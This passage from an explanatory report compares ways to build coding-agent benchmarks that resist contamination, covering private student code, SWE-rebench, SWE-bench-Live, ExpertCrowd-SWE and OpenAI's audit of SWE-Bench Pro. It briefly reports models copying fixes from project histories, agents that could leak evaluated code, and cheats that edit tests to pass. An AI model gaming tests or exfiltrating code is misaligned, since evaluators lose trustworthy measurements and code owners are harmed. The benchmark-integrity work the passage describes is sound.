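where *aₖ* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.2 for 5 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 versions would score almost 4 points too high. That is about as much as some of the contamination effects that the private set was meant to rule out. Limiting the number of submissions helps, as does keeping a few projects for a final test that each developer can take only once.

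### Letting other people check the result

The least revealing option is to publish everything except the code. For *VibeCheck*, Tabassum and colleagues released their prompts, the generated tests, the scores and the analysis scripts. Readers can recalculate the averages and spot inconsistencies, such as a count of 83 test files for the bare model in one table and 86 in another. But they can't run the tests without the code, so they can't tell whether an error the reviewers reported is real. Such a release can also reveal part of the private code, because the 7,300 generated tests call functions in the students' programs by name and include the expected return values.

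A researcher who keeps the test code private can still give other researchers access on request, if they agree not to share it. They can then read the tasks and rerun the agents, which exposes faulty tasks if they look closely. But the original researcher decides who gets access, and may turn away the people most likely to find a mistake. Even with access, if a company has withdrawn the model by the time someone repeats the test, nobody can tell whether a different score comes from the newer model or from an error in the original study.

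Developers can also submit their agents to a closed server, as they did for SWE-bench-secret. Badertdinov and colleagues do something similar with public tasks, testing every model themselves five times with the same prompts and simple scaffold. This prevents some of the misreporting they describe, such as presenting the best of several attempts as a single attempt, but it doesn't address errors in the tasks. If a test requires a function name that the task text omits, every agent fails it, and outsiders see only a low score.

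A closed server can also hide a biased choice of tasks. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of agent tasks from several Tencent teams, raises this objection to Cursor's internal benchmark. Outsiders can't inspect the mix of tasks, rule out that it favors Cursor's own agent, or tell whether the results hold for people who don't use Cursor. The same objection would apply to a university that tests its own agent on its students' code.

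The server also has to prevent submitted agents from leaking the code. An agent can read the code it works on, so it could copy whole files into its log or send them to an outside address. The server should therefore allow traffic only to the model and return only the scores. If the model is commercial, its provider still receives the code.

The fourth option is to publish a sample that resembles the private tasks, so that readers can check its quality and assume that the rest is similar. This assumption fails if the researcher chooses the sample by hand or can publish only the projects of willing teams. Students who are proud of their code are more likely to agree, so the public projects may be tidier and the private tasks may contain more faults. To avoid this, the researcher can ask all teams beforehand to accept either publication or privacy and then draw the public projects at random,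 but fewer teams will agree to that.

Under any of these arrangements, the researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of the test set before the first run. The hash is a short string calculated from the files, and even a small change to a file produces a different string. An auditor who later gets access can use the hash to confirm that nobody has swapped, repaired or removed a task since then, but not to judge whether the original tasks were good.

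### Collecting new public tasks all the time

Public tasks avoid most of these difficulties, and a steady supply of new ones can provide tests too recent to be in the models' training data. SWE-rebench collects such tasks automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories and kept about 153,400 that, among other conditions, resolved an issue and changed the tests. A language model read each project's setup files and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, which left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

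The benchmark began with 294 of these tasks. By June 2026 it had grown to 860, with new tasks every month (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the issues are older than the model's release. This is stricter than using the training cutoff, which comes before the release.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, a similar project at Microsoft. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, with monthly updates planned. An agent installs each project and keeps trying until the project's tests pass. Old projects often break because the installer fetches the latest version of every package, so Zhang and colleagues limit it to versions that existed at the time of the commit. The same restriction would help with student projects from past years.

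Automation saves a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues mention two hand-built sets: SWE-Gym, whose environments alone took over 200 hours to build, and Multi-SWE-bench, whose 1,632 tasks took 68 experts about a year.

The drawback is that people check the tasks less. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge task quality from the labels that engineers had given SWE-bench tasks. On 413 examples, it was right 67% of the time about whether the tests were sound and 79% about whether the issue was clear. But 329 of the examples had the same label for clarity, so a program that always gave that label would be right 80% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue text, which lowers every agent's score.

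That makes it hard to interpret a drop in score from an old benchmark to a new one. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April, and faulty tasks could account for some of the difference. Comparing two versions of the model is more informative. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. If the update had made the model better at fixing bugs in general, both scores should have risen. The March version may have been exposed to SWE-bench or tuned for it, or the new tasks may have happened not to suit it.

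The fix in each of these tasks is new, and usually the issue is too, but the rest of the project may have been public for years, so a model can still have learned its layout in training. Right after a model's release, there may also be only a month's worth of tasks newer than the model. With 50 such tasks, the 95% margin of error at a score of 50% is 14 percentage points, no better than a researcher might get from 15 student projects with ten tasks each.

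### Writing new tasks for public code

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses public projects, with engineers who know them writing changes that nobody has made yet. The engineers may not use a bug that someone has already fixed in public, or any code from an employer or client. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. Thirty-nine engineers took part, and the final 100 tasks come from 17 of them.

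Authors also write the grading rules, which give partial credit. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. If a solution meets it to the degree *cᵢ*, between 0 and 1, the score is

*Σ wᵢcᵢ*

unless the solution breaks one of two kinds of rule. A failed "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests alone, reduces the score to 0. A failed "blocker" caps it, for example at 0.6. A solution that meets 90% of the criteria by weight but fails such a blocker would therefore score 0.6.

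Before accepting a task, the software confirms that the reference solution scores 1 and the unchanged project scores 0. For 35 tasks, the grader must also accept a second correct solution, and for 30 it must reject a deliberate cheat, such as a change that edits the tests. A researcher could run all these checks on student projects.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%. The final tasks were the ones that current models found hard, so these scores are a poor guide to how the models handle an average request. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* acknowledges that the models have probably trained on the projects' code. They cannot have learned the solutions from the public web, at least until a project's own developers make the same change. The team watches the projects for such changes.

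*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* instead releases everything, including the tests and the reference solutions. Its 80 coding tasks are short, casual requests written as if from a colleague, such as a product manager or a tester. Of these, 34 come from real changes to open-source projects, 24 use code that the team rewrote from scratch, and 22 use invented projects. Because the team wrote new requests, an agent can't find the original discussion by searching for the wording. But a model may have trained on the original change, and future models may train on the whole release. The team plans to replace the tasks from time to time and can add canary strings.

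*SWE Atlas* is equally open, with 284 new tasks on 18 public repositories. For two of the three task types, its developers compared the agents' solutions with the reference solutions and found no clear sign of copying from memory. This is evidence only against word-for-word memorization.

### Does a copyleft license keep code out of training data?

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro relies on companies not training on copyleft code. But a company might train on the code anyway, or get it through a copy that has lost its license.

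*AgentSeal*, an audit that used a software tool of the same name, looked for such copies of the 731 public tasks and found text from the reference solutions to 234 of them (32%) in repositories other than the original. Some of these repositories are forks, course projects or collections built by other researchers. The audit has no dates for the copies, so many may have appeared only after the benchmark did, and it does not count them as proof that any model trained on a solution.

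Stronger evidence covers fewer tasks. In 12 cases (1.6%), the benchmark's content matched an index of code that comes with the tool. The audit also checked The Stack v2 with a Bloom filter, a compact index that can give false matches but never misses a real one, and reports 76 "source repositories" as probable members. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has only 11 repositories, so the 76 are more likely tasks. Since The Stack v2 excludes copyleft code, these matches could be false alarms, or copies with no license or a different one.

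The audit found the grading tests in the original pull requests of 148 tasks (20.2%). It also found about three quarters of the reference solutions in the projects' current main versions. Nobody had to leak this material, because the projects are public, and a license only affects what careful companies do with them.

The copyleft argument is plausible for companies that filter by license, but it guarantees nothing and doesn't cover run-time leakage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

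### Who would find the broken tasks?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much checking a test set can need. An automatic filter screened the task texts, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). No source describes a similar review of the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

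OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, including tests that required details the task text didn't mention, task texts that left out whole requirements, and task texts that misled the agent. In one task, the examples began with one space but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

The remaining type, tests that check too little, lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named it most often, for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best model had scored 80.3% even though 30% of the tasks were broken, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. Lucky guesses, fixes in the project history or earlier exposure could explain others.

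Because the tasks were public, OpenAI could do this work, as could the user who noticed that the containers held the fixes. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's findings to July 8, 2026, about ten months after the benchmark came out and less than five months after OpenAI recommended it. The benchmark had these problems even though professional engineers had built the containers and people had rewritten every task and reviewed the tests. A university researcher with a smaller budget should expect to make similar mistakes.

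Only people with access to a private test set can find flaws in its tasks. The researcher has access but is likely to overlook the same gaps in the task text on a second reading. A full review on OpenAI's scale would mean giving the code to several engineers. Automatic checks with a commercial model would send its provider the tests and reference solutions, which careful grading withholds. A model with public weights could do the first check on a local machine instead.

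Even a small outside review can reveal whether many tasks are broken. If a share *b* of the tasks is broken and the reviewer recognizes every broken task, the chance of finding none in *m* randomly chosen tasks is (1 − *b*)*ᵐ*. With 30% broken and ten tasks reviewed, that chance is under 3%, so one trustworthy person would almost certainly find a broken task within a few days. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the share precisely, because finding three broken ones is compatible with anything from 7% to 65% in the whole set. If only 5% of the tasks were broken, the reviewer would find none of them 60% of the time.

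Students can often still explain what their program was supposed to do, which gives student projects an advantage over code from a distant company or a large open-source project. If the researcher pays a few of them to read the tasks and the failed attempts, they may spot a test that contradicts the intended behavior faster than an engineer who has never seen the program.

### Four kinds of test code compared

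A test can stop being useful even if its code is kept private. The best model already solved 87.5% of the private tasks in *IDE-Bench*, which leaves little room to measure progress. Public benchmarks can stop being useful just as fast. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The table assumes that the private code has never been public and that the researcher blocks run-time leakage.

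| | Private student projects | Company code | Newly collected public tasks | Fixed public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | Low at first, but grows with every test of a commercial model | Low at first, with the same risk from testing | New fixes in projects that models may know well | Code and fixes are public, and often the tests too |
| **Realism** | Complete programs, but small and often poorly tested | Closest to paid work, including in-house libraries | Real issues in maintained open-source projects | Real issues, often from a few famous projects |
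| **Cost** | Cheap code, but much work on consent, repairs and tests | Buying or negotiating access, then much the same work | A large effort to automate, then little per task | Almost nothing for those who reuse them |
| **Auditability** | Only people with access, though the authors can often help | Only people with access, and contracts may limit it further | Open to anyone, but few people check each task | Open to anyone, and outsiders do find faults |
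| **Useful life** | Until a copy leaks, a provider trains on the code, or agents solve nearly everything | The same | Each task lasts until models train on it, and new ones replace it | About 18 months for SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI |
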